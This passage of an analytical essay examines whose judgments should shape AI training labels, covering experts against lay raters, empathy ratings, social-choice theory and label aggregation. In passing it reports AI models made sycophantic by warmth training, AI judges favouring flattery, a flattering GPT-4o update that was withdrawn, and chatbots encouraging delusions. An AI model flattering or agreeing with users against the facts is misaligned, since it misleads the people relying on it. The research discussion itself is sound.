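The physicians who set the labels may also have been biased. Three of the four later scored the doctors' answers too, knowing which answers came from the AI system, and they rated the AI answers as much less accurate. Six other physicians scored both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference. The two groups were different people, so the contrast doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason to hide an answer's source from expert raters as well as lay ones. Lay participants were also biased, trusting the high-accuracy AI answers more when a label attributed them to a doctor.

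Shekar and colleagues tested only GPT-3, which is long obsolete. They expect their findings to carry over to newer models, because those can also produce fluent but false statements. Better models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't help a lay rater recognize the ones that remain.

Errors that annotators can't spot weaken the training signal or even reverse it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one of two equally clear answers contains a serious medical error, and that doctors would pick the correct answer 90 percent of the time but lay raters only 55 percent. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct answer scores higher by ln(0.90 / 0.10), or about 2.2, with doctors' votes, but only by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, with lay votes. If the wrong answer is also easier to read, and lay raters pick the correct answer only 45 percent of the time, a reward model trained on their votes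 learns to score the wrong answer higher.

### Who can judge whether a reply is empathetic?

Training also affects how people judge emotional support. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Three communication experts and a varying number of crowdworkers answered 21 questions from four published sets, such as whether the supporter validated the person's emotions or shifted the focus to themselves.

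The experts agreed with one another at a median kappa of 0.58, but the median kappa between the experts' typical rating and the crowdworkers' was only 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but the individual values it lists have a median of 0.33.) Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions, while the experts judged what the supporters wrote.

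Experts and crowdworkers disagreed most sharply about replies that the experts considered dismissive. In 48 percent of the conversations with such a reply, at least one crowdworker thought the same supporter had validated the person's feelings or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others saw validation, understanding and encouragement to say more.

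The 48 percent makes individual crowdworkers sound more confused than they probably were. These conversations typically had three crowdworkers each. If each of them independently had a 20 percent chance of seeing validation or understanding in a dismissive reply, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.80³ = 0.488

So four out of five individual crowd judgments could have avoided the mistake, if it is a mistake, and the figure would be the same. The figure also comes from a pilot set of only 50 conversations, and the dismissive ones were only part of that set.

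For some conversations, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six questions about how a reply made them feel, the support-seekers agreed with the crowdworkers at a median kappa of 0.33 and with the experts at 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the closer agreement with crowdworkers may only reflect generous scoring. If support-seekers and crowdworkers both stay near the top of the scale out of politeness while experts use the middle, those two groups will appear to agree even if they rank the replies differently.

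That caution is reasonable, but it doesn't make the experts' ratings valid on those questions. The experts had to predict how far a reply would make the person feel understood, accepted or cared for. They agreed fairly well with one another, but their predictions barely matched what the person reported. Their shared training may have taught them a common standard that differs from how support-seekers respond. Experts have a better claim to authority on questions that can be answered from the text regardless of the person's feelings, such as whether the supporter paraphrased what the person had said.

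Unlike Kumar and colleagues, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose lay raters for *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*. They wanted to identify which patient messages call for an empathetic reply, since sympathy can be out of place for a purely factual question. They argue that empathy is subjective, that the patient is the one who will experience the reply, and that clinicians often overlook emotional cues because they are concentrating on the diagnosis. They cite research in which clinicians missed 70 to 90 percent of opportunities for empathy.

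Their argument supports asking patients, but the two people they hired to label messages were not the patients who had written them. Both were from Pakistan; one was a computer science graduate and the other had a master's degree in linguistics. After training on 200 messages, the two labeled 1,296 more. They agreed 76 percent of the time on whether a message called for a warm or compassionate response (a kappa of 0.52) and 69 percent of the time on whether the reply should show an understanding of the patient's feelings or situation (0.40). Lay raters reading someone else's message have to guess at the patient's feelings, just as clinicians do, and these two disagreed too often for either one's judgment to simply stand in for the patient's view.

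Doctors and patients may mean different things by "empathy". According to *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, recent studies suggest that laypeople tend to define a clinician's empathy by the quality of the whole relationship, whereas physicians put relatively more weight on their own emotions.

Chatbots do very well by lay standards. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which all 19 measured effects favored AI-written replies over human ones for empathy. In the paper's first study, three language models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters gave the human replies 3.71 for empathy and each model's replies between 4.14 and 4.20.

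The researchers then labelled each part of a reply by its purpose. About 90 percent of the models' replies opened the same way, restating the person's situation and validating their feelings before turning to advice and information, compared with 61 percent of the human replies. Depending on the model, 89 to 99 percent of replies included advice, and at most 11 percent included a question.

In one of the sets of questions that Kumar and colleagues used, encouraging the person to say more counts as a strength and unsolicited advice counts as a fault. An expert using those criteria might mark down replies that lay raters rate highly, though people who post their problems on Reddit are often asking for advice.

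The formula also shows a limit of preference labels in general. An annotator who reads one reply can't tell that it follows a template, but someone who confides in a chatbot every evening will eventually notice. People also rate the same reply as less empathetic when they believe an AI system wrote it, so a label from an annotator who doesn't know the source may overstate how much the reply will comfort a user who does.

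### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

An answer can be both accurate and empathetic. A doctor can tell a frightened patient kindly that a treatment won't work. The clinicians in Ayers and colleagues' study rated ChatGPT's answers higher for both information and empathy. However, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, notes that higher empathy scores sometimes went with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

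The conflict seems to become more serious in training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) gives its central finding in its title. Sycophantic models flatter users or agree with them too readily. The researchers prepared warmer versions of existing answers, with instructions to use caring language, reassure users and validate their feelings. The instructions also required every factual detail to stay the same, so the warm answers were supposed to be as correct as the originals.

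One possible explanation is that a model learns more from such examples than their author intended. In ordinary writing, people who comfort someone also tend to avoid contradicting them. A model trained to validate feelings may therefore start to validate beliefs too, and agree with an upset user who is mistaken instead of correcting them. If so, the conflict comes from habits that usually accompany warmth, and developers might reduce it with examples of warm replies that correct the user. The rewriting could also have introduced errors despite the instructions.

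How much people like flattery depends on how researchers measure it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it with questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared to classical techniques. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, showing no clear preference for it. Three AI judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Replacing human annotators with these judges might therefore produce a more flattering model. But the people in the study were reading praise addressed to someone else, and people may find flattery harder to resist when it's about them.

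When users rate a chatbot's answers, the people giving the feedback are also the ones being flattered. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it because it made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that some testers had doubts about the model's behavior before the release, but that it gave more weight to favorable feedback from users.

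A user who approves of a reply judges only that reply, usually within seconds. An experienced tester who has seen hundreds of replies is better placed to notice that the model agrees with everybody. Both judgments can be correct, since each reply may please its reader while the overall pattern harms users. But the episode doesn't show that testers should always overrule users. It became public because the release went wrong, and outsiders rarely hear of cases where testers had doubts and users turned out to be right.

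### How often do experts agree with one another?

Physicians can agree almost perfectly when the question is whether something happened. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a test of whether chatbots give in to pressure from simulated emergency patients, two physicians independently reviewed 95 conversations. One judged that the chatbot had given in in 45.3 percent of them and the other in 44.2 percent (kappa 0.94). They agreed less closely on the vaguer category of whether the chatbot had avoided the issue (5.3 and 10.5 percent).

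Agreement was far lower when physicians had to choose between competing values. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians each chose a course of action in 50 difficult cases. Their kappa was 0.24, about as low as that of the ordinary annotators in MultiPref. Depending on the pair, two physicians made the same choice in 38 to 82 percent of cases. The researchers had selected cases that involve values, so physicians would surely agree more often in routine practice. But a developer who labeled these cases with one doctor's choices would be training on that doctor's priorities.

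The twelve language models in the same study agreed with each other more often, in 60 to 92 percent of cases. AI judges could therefore lead a developer to believe that doctors agree on questions where they are divided.

Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency in each expert's own judgments. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores were the same. The rest had moved by just one point, 37.5 percent up and 25 percent down, which is fairly steady for such a subjective task. The paper doesn't give the number of repeated scores, which could be as small as eight because all three shares are multiples of one eighth.

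Lin and colleagues also adjusted a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, to imitate each of the nine experts. Given a description of an expert's professional background, the model matched that expert's exact scores 20 to 39 percent of the time. Adding the expert's own written scoring criteria made the match worse for seven experts and better for only one. It seems that experts can have a preference articulation gap too. Lin and colleagues suggest that much professional judgment is tacit, but they note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalizing. A model this small may also be poor at applying written criteria.

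The model matched an average of 36 percent of the experts' scores for technical validity, but only 4 percent for innovativeness. The researchers attribute this gap to the outside knowledge and value judgments that some qualities require. That can't be the whole explanation, because estimating the size of a market also takes outside knowledge, and the model matched 34 percent of those scores. Random guessing would match more than 4 percent even on a ten-point scale, so the model probably scored innovativeness consistently too high or too low.

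### Which disagreements can expertise settle?

When an expert and a lay rater choose different answers, they may disagree about a fact, about what a quality such as empathy means, or about how much each quality matters. Expertise helps much more with some of these disagreements than with others.

| Disagreement | Example | What expertise can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Will this surgery help? | Often settles it |
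| Meaning of empathy | Was the reply dismissive? | Settles it for features of the text, but not for how the person felt |
| Importance | Is a kinder answer worth a small loss of detail? | Predicts the consequences of each choice |

Expert raters are most clearly useful in disputes about fact, because whether surgery treats a condition doesn't depend on how many annotators think it does. Experts can still be wrong or biased, as the physicians who knew which answers came from GPT-3 may have been, so a developer needs several experts and should hide the source of each answer from them. When evidence is missing, an expert can at least recognize that. When someone on the telemedicine site asked whether medical marijuana was safe alongside a pacemaker and two blood pressure drugs, the doctor replied that no clinical trial had tested it.

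In disputes about meaning, whose answer to use depends largely on what the developer asks. A trained reader should answer "Did the supporter ask about the person's feelings?", while "Did you feel understood?" is for the person who received the reply. Experts can also help judge whether feeling understood did the person any good, which neither question covers. Kumar and colleagues mention reports of chatbots that encouraged delusions or increased users' emotional dependence. A user affected in this way might sincerely give every reply full marks, and recognizing the harm would take a clinician or evidence from many users over time.

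Disputes about importance remain even when everyone accepts the same scores. Suppose a rater's overall judgment of an answer is

overall score = *w* × quality of information + (1 − *w*) × empathy

where *w* is the weight the rater gives to information. In the head injury case, the physician's answer led by 0.34 points on information and trailed by 2.34 on empathy. It wins overall only if

0.34 × *w* > 2.34 × (1 − *w*)

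which requires *w* to be above 0.87. A rater would have to care about seven times as much about information as about empathy to prefer the physician's answer. The formula treats a point of empathy as comparable to a point of information, which is a simplification, but it shows how two people can agree on every score and still choose differently.

Medical knowledge affects the weight indirectly. Most people would raise *w* if a doctor told them that the missing detail was a symptom of bleeding in the brain. But once everyone understands the risks, the doctor has no medical fact left to correct a patient who would accept a slightly higher risk for a reply that doesn't frighten them. Medical training had not given the 25 physicians who split over the difficult cases a common set of weights. Whether some people are better judges of such trade-offs, or have more right to make them, is a moral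 question.

A developer can often find out why experts and lay raters disagree about a label by removing the possible causes one at a time. Lay raters would first choose between two answers, then be told of any factual errors and choose again. Those who switch were missing a fact. The rest would then get a precise definition of the quality they are judging. A rater who still prefers the warmer answer, despite knowing its errors, has a different priority from the expert. Hiring annotators with better medical training would replace that priority without showing that it was mistaken.

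## On what grounds could anyone's preferences count?

When a doctor and a patient agree on the facts but weigh empathy differently, a developer has to decide whose priorities the model should learn. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three choices: standing (whose preferences count), measurement (how to find out what those preferences are), and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum was discussing AI systems that would act on society's overall ethical views, but anyone who builds a preference dataset faces the same choices.

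Baum gives the example of a self-driving car, citing a study which found that different ways of programming such cars changed their energy efficiency per mile by 13 percent. Passengers may want to arrive sooner, while nearly everyone else would benefit from less pollution. A developer whose car learns its driving style from its passengers gives standing only to them. How preferences are measured also affects the result. An environmentalist who drives fast would get one setting if the car copied her driving and another if it asked her how people ought to drive.

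Developers can't leave these choices to the AI system or to the public, because someone must first decide whom to ask. Baum points out that women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, a company that surveys a thousand people about who should have a say has already chosen those people. This is a good argument against the idea that developers can stay neutral by consulting society. It is a weaker objection to the argument from fairness, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, because an imperfect vote can still be fairer than no vote.

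### Three jobs an annotator might have

Whose preferences should count also depends on what the designers want labels for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can then overrule any label they think is wrong. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, and it would be irrational for the designers to ignore good evidence. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public. Their decision then gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers still disagree, much as the losing side accepts an election result.

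Coyne works out what each role implies for the design of a labeling project. The table separates evidence about facts from evidence about community views because the two call for different methods.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
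| What to ask | Which answer fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
| How to check labels | Designers' own labels, agreement among annotators | Agreement among annotators | Neither of these | Neither of these |
| How to combine labels | One majority label | Usually one majority label | The share of votes on each side | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

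Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a joke offensive and the designers think it is harmless. If the annotators' job is to extend the designers' judgment, the designers can relabel the joke and explain the policy again. If the votes are evidence of what the community thinks, the training target should be 60 percent offensive rather than the single label "offensive". If the annotators have authority and decide by majority, the joke counts as offensive and the designers have to accept it.

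On factual questions, Coyne's case for a single majority label rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting. When people judge independently, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be right only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 45 percent chance, like the lay raters in the invented example of a readable medical error, the majority will be right only about 16 percent of the time.

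Some of these roles conflict with each other. A developer can't claim that annotators have independent authority and also remove those who disagree with the designers, because the screening destroys that independence. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since annotators can't follow both the designers' opinion and the facts when the two differ. Coyne allows an exception when the designers want labels to follow the facts or the community's standards. Evidence and authority can be compatible, which Coyne illustrates with the political philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives to juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to be correct and because the jurors were chosen at random.

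Coyne finds minor conflicts of this kind in well-known projects. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors for agreement with its researchers, but also asked them how well they could recognize sensitive speech about different groups, which matters mainly if they know something the researchers don't. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide what "harmless" meant, but discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which mixed its own opinions into theirs. Vague instructions can also cause trouble, because annotators who have to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own views or their community's. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators agree so little. That is plausible, since detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment, but nobody seems to have compared instructions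 written for the three roles.

Coyne recommends using separate annotators and methods for each quality being judged. Knowledgeable people would check facts, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, and the company would set the tone to its own taste. A representative sample of the public would decide how to handle political controversies. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He gives this question to the public, even though who won is a matter of fact. That seems right only if the developer splits the question further, so that the public decides whether the chatbot discusses the election but not who it says won.

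After dividing the task, the developer has to combine the scores. In the head injury case, one group could score information and another empathy, but someone would still have to decide how to weight the two. Coyne acknowledges this and replies that the same three roles apply to the choice of weights. He adds that any method that ends in a single score contains such weights, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately. Dividing the task therefore doesn't settle who should have the final say.

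### The company and its users

Coyne thinks a company that sells a chatbot has some claim to decide how it behaves, because the company has to answer for the chatbot, owns it, and has a reputation to protect. If the company makes the decisions, it is also clear whom to blame when something goes wrong, whereas a company that defers to annotators can blame them instead. Coyne warns of a kind of laundering, in which a company keeps most of the control but advertises that independent people made the decisions.

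Ownership is a good reason to let a company choose between a cheerful tone and a neutral one, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how much risk other people should bear. Carmakers own their designs, but they don't set the legal limits on exhaust fumes. Responsibility doesn't require control over the standard either, since a company can be held responsible for breaking a rule that someone else wrote.

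Users have a more direct claim because the answer is for them. When someone wants a short reply in plain language, it is hard to see who could have a better right to decide. The developer might honor that claim better by giving each user a setting than by averaging other people's labels. The claim weakens when the answer harms someone else. For example, a user who asks for a fake product review will be pleased with a convincing one, but the shoppers it misleads will never rate it.

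### Everyone affected

The misled shoppers might claim standing under the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects has a right to take part in making it. Philosophers usually discuss this principle in connection with voting. The principle appeals to the idea of self-government, since people shouldn't have to live with decisions they had no control over.

But the principle is hard to apply, because who is affected often depends on what is decided. Suppose a developer is deciding whether its chatbot should give detailed advice on fasting. Giving the advice may harm people with eating disorders, while withholding it denies useful help to people who fast for religious reasons. The developer can't know which group the decision will affect until it has decided, so it seems that both should take part.

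In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) concludes that the all-affected-interests principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. That is almost everyone, because any dollar or hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to another. Goodin accepts that, ideally, almost every person on Earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made. He agrees that this is impractical and proposes looking for the closest workable arrangement.

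Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, agrees with Goodin's reading of the principle but thinks that a principle that includes everyone is useless for its original purpose of deciding whom to include. Whatever makes it unwise to ask everyone may also make it unwise to ask a very large group, so the largest group a developer can afford to consult isn't necessarily the next best choice.

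The two also disagree about whether including too many people does harm. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, but on which a million unaffected people also vote. Goodin replies that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. But with a million random voters, one side typically gets about 1,000 more votes than the other. Even if all 1,000 affected people voted the same way, the others would outvote them about 16 percent of the time.

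Lagerspetz's own, more serious objection is that outsiders don't vote at random, because they have prejudices, trivial interests and opinions about how other people should live. If 50.1 percent of the million opposed what the affected people unanimously wanted, the affected people would lose by 1,000 votes. Something similar could happen in an annotator pool where everyone votes on answers about using a wheelchair but hardly anyone uses one.

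A rival principle gives a say to those who have to obey a decision, whether or not it affects them much. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution, when she argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) finds problems even with the best version of this principle. The principle also fits chatbots poorly. A user has to accept a refusal in one conversation but can often try another chatbot, and the shopper who reads a fake review isn't subject to the chatbot's rules.

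### People with the most at stake

Some people have much more to lose from a bad answer than others. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö contrasts giving all affected people an equal chance to take part with giving each person influence in proportion to their stake. He thinks proportional influence fits better if democracy is a way of adding up people's interests.

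Suppose 2 percent of people face a serious risk from a certain kind of answer, and each has 20 times as much at stake as anyone else. If the developer weights votes by stake, the share of the vote held by this group is

(0.02 × 20) / (0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.29

So their influence rises from 2 to 29 percent, although the rest could still outvote them. The result depends heavily on the figure of 20, and there is no agreed way to measure it. People would have a reason to exaggerate if the developer asked how much they had at stake.

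People at risk may also know things that others don't. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. People in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, which is a reason to include a wide range of people, even in numbers that don't match the population. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have about ten members in a representative sample of 1,000. They may be enough to point out a harm that everyone else has overlooked, but they would lose any vote about it.

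People who are exposed to a harm don't necessarily judge it well. In the study of social media posts that Homan and colleagues cite, people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to call a post toxic. A developer could therefore ask people at risk to describe possible harms and then check their reports, without assuming that those people all want the same rule.

### A sample of the public

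Coyne thinks a random, representative group, which he calls a "mini-legislature", could have authority where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no fact would settle the matter. Few people would accept one randomly chosen annotator deciding for them, but a representative group seems more acceptable, and some philosophers would choose lawmakers the same way. The company would also have to agree to be bound by the group's decisions.

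That agreement is a weak point. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then stay out of their decisions. But laws often protect an agency from a minister who dislikes its rulings, whereas a company can usually dissolve a panel at will. Unless the company commits itself in advance, the panel keeps its authority only as long as the company likes the results.

The company must also decide which public to represent. Goodin returns to this problem in a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022). He argues that it once made sense for neighbors to vote together because they had the most frequent and far-reaching dealings with one another. Now that people affect each other over great distances, the same reasoning supports giving votes to people far away. This makes it hard to justify giving the public of one country final authority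 over a chatbot with users all over the world.

Even a sample of all the world's adults would leave out many people. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Parents may protect their children's interests, but younger people hold different views on some topics, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people. Future generations can't take part at all, but Baum discusses having proxies speak for them and for animals. Lagerspetz thinks speaking for future people might lead to better decisions but doesn't count as participation, because people who don't exist can't authorize anyone to represent them.

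Xu and colleagues argue that the variety of people's judgments is valuable in itself, beyond any improvement to the model. They compare an AI system to a court, which must issue a single ruling but records dissenting opinions. A developer who needs one policy on a divisive topic could likewise keep the minority's labels and reasons, so that people can reconsider the policy later. This would show the minority more respect than deleting its labels, although the policy would still go against its view.

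### Are there experts on what is right?

Doctors can often settle questions of medical fact, but philosophers have long disputed whether anyone has similar expertise about moral trade-offs. Leading British philosophers in the mid-20th century thought no one did. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and can't be true or false, so people who looked to moral philosophers for guidance were making a mistake. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong.

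Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, disagreed with both. Since no society's moral code is perfect and undisputed, people have to work out for themselves what to do, which takes skill. Someone who wonders whether it's right to eat meat needs facts about animal suffering, farming, health and the world's food supply. They have to decide which facts are relevant, combine them with their moral views and watch for bias, since they may want to go on eating meat. Singer argues that someone with practice in moral argument and time to think should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without either.

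Much of this advantage isn't special to philosophers, since a developer could give ordinary annotators more time and better information. The claim that philosophers are less prone to bias is also doubtful, because experiments so far have given little reason to believe it. Their practice in spotting contradictions is a more plausible source of expertise. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015), Singer describes much of his work as showing that common moral beliefs are inconsistent. For example, most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn people who fail to save a distant child at a similar cost.

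Singer recognizes that people can respond to an argument like this either by giving more to distant children or by deciding that it isn't wrong to let the child in the pond drown. Hardly anyone would choose the latter, but logic alone doesn't rule it out. An ethicist could similarly show annotators that their labels for two requests conflict. The annotators would then know that they had to change a label, but they would still have to decide which one.

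Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, argues that philosophers aren't moral experts because modern moral theories rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and use. Even if philosophers are better at developing it into a full set of judgments, Archard thinks they shouldn't want others to defer to them, for reasons of personal autonomy and democracy. Archard rejects several of the usual arguments for the view that philosophers aren't moral experts, including that they disagree too much and that nobody can tell who the experts are. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejects the argument from common-sense morality.

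Archard's argument seems to prove less than he wants. Grammar also rests on how ordinary people speak, yet linguists know things about it that most speakers don't. But a linguist who said nearly all speakers of a language were using it wrongly would misunderstand what grammar is. If morality is similar, experts could correct people's reasoning in particular cases but couldn't overrule widely shared convictions altogether.

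Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that even if experts know better, that doesn't give them a right to rule. A neighbor who knows more about nutrition than you do has no right to decide what you eat. For Estlund, political authority needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and people can reasonably dispute who the moral experts are.

Estlund's objection applies to giving experts authority, so they can still supply evidence. A developer who asks a pharmacist to check a dose isn't giving the pharmacist authority over anyone. The objection also counts against a company that imposes its own moral views on the grounds that its staff have thought harder about them. It has less force for a chatbot than for a government, because governments can compel people, while users can usually stop using a chatbot. It would have more force if people had to use a particular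 chatbot to deal with their employer or a public office.

### When should a preference not count?

People with a good claim to standing can still have preferences that deserve little weight. Some preferences rest on mistakes, such as the lay raters' preference for a readable answer that contains a medical error. Others form when people get used to having very little. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Jon Elster discussed them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach must be sour.

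If chatbots have always handled someone's language badly, that person may give full marks to an answer that an English speaker would find poor. A developer who takes such scores at face value will see no reason to improve the chatbot. But discarding the scores would be disrespectful, since people with few options may still know what they want. It would be better to show them a clearly better answer and ask them to score both. If they still prefer the first answer, low expectations are less likely to explain their high score.

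Hostile preferences are harder to deal with, because more information may not change them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users who talked to it, and they soon taught it to be obscene. Baum considers excluding people with extreme antisocial views, much as some democracies take the vote away from convicted criminals. Someone would have to decide who counts as antisocial, and ideas about that have changed greatly over time. Excluding people also removes their harmless preferences, such as how long they like answers to be.

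A developer could discount a hostile preference without excluding the person who holds it, but a label doesn't show why the annotator chose it. One annotator may choose an insulting joke out of hatred and another because it's the funnier of the two. Developers would probably have to set limits beforehand, such as no threats, and count everyone's votes within them, which gives a lot of power to whoever sets the limits. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum also considers people who try to change the combined result by influencing whose views count or how they are measured. Baum thinks some of this manipulation may be good, so developers would need to make ethical judgments about which kinds to resist.

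Because people's preferences can be mistaken, a common proposal is to follow the ones they would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. As with changing norms, the result depends on how a developer estimates these preferences. Baum asks whether people should reflect alone or together. Discussion may make people kinder to one another, but it can also lead to groupthink and favoritism. The developer would also have to decide how to handle any contradictions that remain.

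Reflection can also lead to terrible views. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that it's wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks Benatar's views were probably better before he reflected. The example persuades only people who already reject Benatar's conclusion, and they are judging it by something other than how carefully he reflected. This is a problem for the informed-preference view, which was supposed to make careful reflection the standard.

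Full information can also change what a person needs. A patient who knew all of medicine wouldn't want a chatbot to explain a diagnosis, but the actual patient does. Philosophers often respond by asking what the informed person would want for their uninformed self. This works for the patient, but the informed person is then like a doctor advising a patient, and the developer still has to ask how far one person's knowledge should override what another says they want.

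### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should be aligned with standards suited to their social roles, rather than with preferences, and that the people with a stake in each role should agree on its standards. A student may prefer a tutor who writes the essay for them, but a good tutor helps the student learn to write it. The student's preferences would still be useful evidence of what helps that student, but they would not determine the purpose of tutoring.

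Role-based standards deal well with some of the problems above. A tutor's role gives a reason to ignore a student's wish to cheat, and that reason doesn't depend on a theory of what the student would want after ideal reflection. Annotators would also have a clearer job, because they could judge whether an answer met a tutoring standard instead of saying which answer they liked.

A general-purpose chatbot may act as a tutor, a search engine and a confidant in the same conversation, and people disagree about what some of these roles require. The standards of existing professions can serve as a starting point, but they may also protect the professionals' own interests. For example, doctors might write a rule that sends patients to a doctor more often than patients would like. The developer therefore still has to decide who gets to negotiate the standards, which again means choosing between rival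 claims to a say.

### What happens when companies ask the public?

Companies have usually written the standards themselves. Kirk and colleagues report that Google defined safety for LaMDA, an early chatbot, by objectives drawn from its own AI principles. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's reviewers detailed guidelines on political bias and controversy. Developers can even decide small matters of taste, as when DeepMind told annotators in its guidelines for one system that "answers which make you read less are better". Kirk and colleagues stress that someone chooses which qualities to measure before anyone defines them. Even an annotator with complete freedom to interpret "harmless" can't add a quality that the company left out.

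Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a language model judge answers by a written list of principles, makes the company's role easier to see. Coyne points out that principles specific enough to guide a model reflect some of the preferences of the people who wrote them. When the model applies the principles, it also draws on ideas about words such as "harmful" from its training text. Its verdicts therefore combine the company's judgment with a rough record of other people's, with no annotators involved.

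In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked members of the American public to supply the principles. In this exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI*, people proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles, trained a model on it and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own list. The two lists overlapped, but the public's emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. The models performed similarly on general tests, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

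Coyne sees this as a mix of authority and evidence, in which the AI judge extends the decisions of a representative body instead of the company's. That may be too generous, because the participants came from one country and the researchers decided which statements to combine and how to phrase them as principles. The comparison also can't show that public involvement caused the lower bias. The lists differed in wording and content, and a company that wrote the same principles without asking anyone should get much the same model.

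For its 2025 collective alignment survey, OpenAI asked people in several countries to rank possible answers to questions that involve values. It then compared their rankings with its existing Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with the document, and it adopted some changes where they didn't. The survey is useful evidence about particular rules, but weaker evidence that the public would have written a similar document, because OpenAI chose the questions and people could rank only the answers they saw.

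When a small team at a company writes the principles, it can make them consistent and cover technical dangers that most people have never thought about, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. A public exercise is more likely to reveal what the team overlooked, as the disability principle suggests. But Anthropic and OpenAI both decided themselves which of the public's suggestions to adopt, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. To give them authority, a company would have to promise in advance to adopt their decisions, even those it disliked, within stated limits.

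## Can a rule for combining labels settle the disagreement?

A developer that has decided whose preferences count still needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's labels into one training target. Different rules can produce different winners from the same labels.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a worrying test result, and raters compare three answers. Answer A is accurate and blunt, B is accurate and warm, and C is warm and vague. Fifty-five percent of the raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

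| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C unanimously. But if the developer compares every pair equally often and fits the Bradley–Terry model, B comes first, with a score 0.53 above A's and 1.52 above C's. Those scores imply that B beats A 63 percent of the time, when the actual figure is 45 percent. No three scores can reproduce all three results, and the best overall fit reverses the result between A and B because doing so brings it closer to B's win over C.

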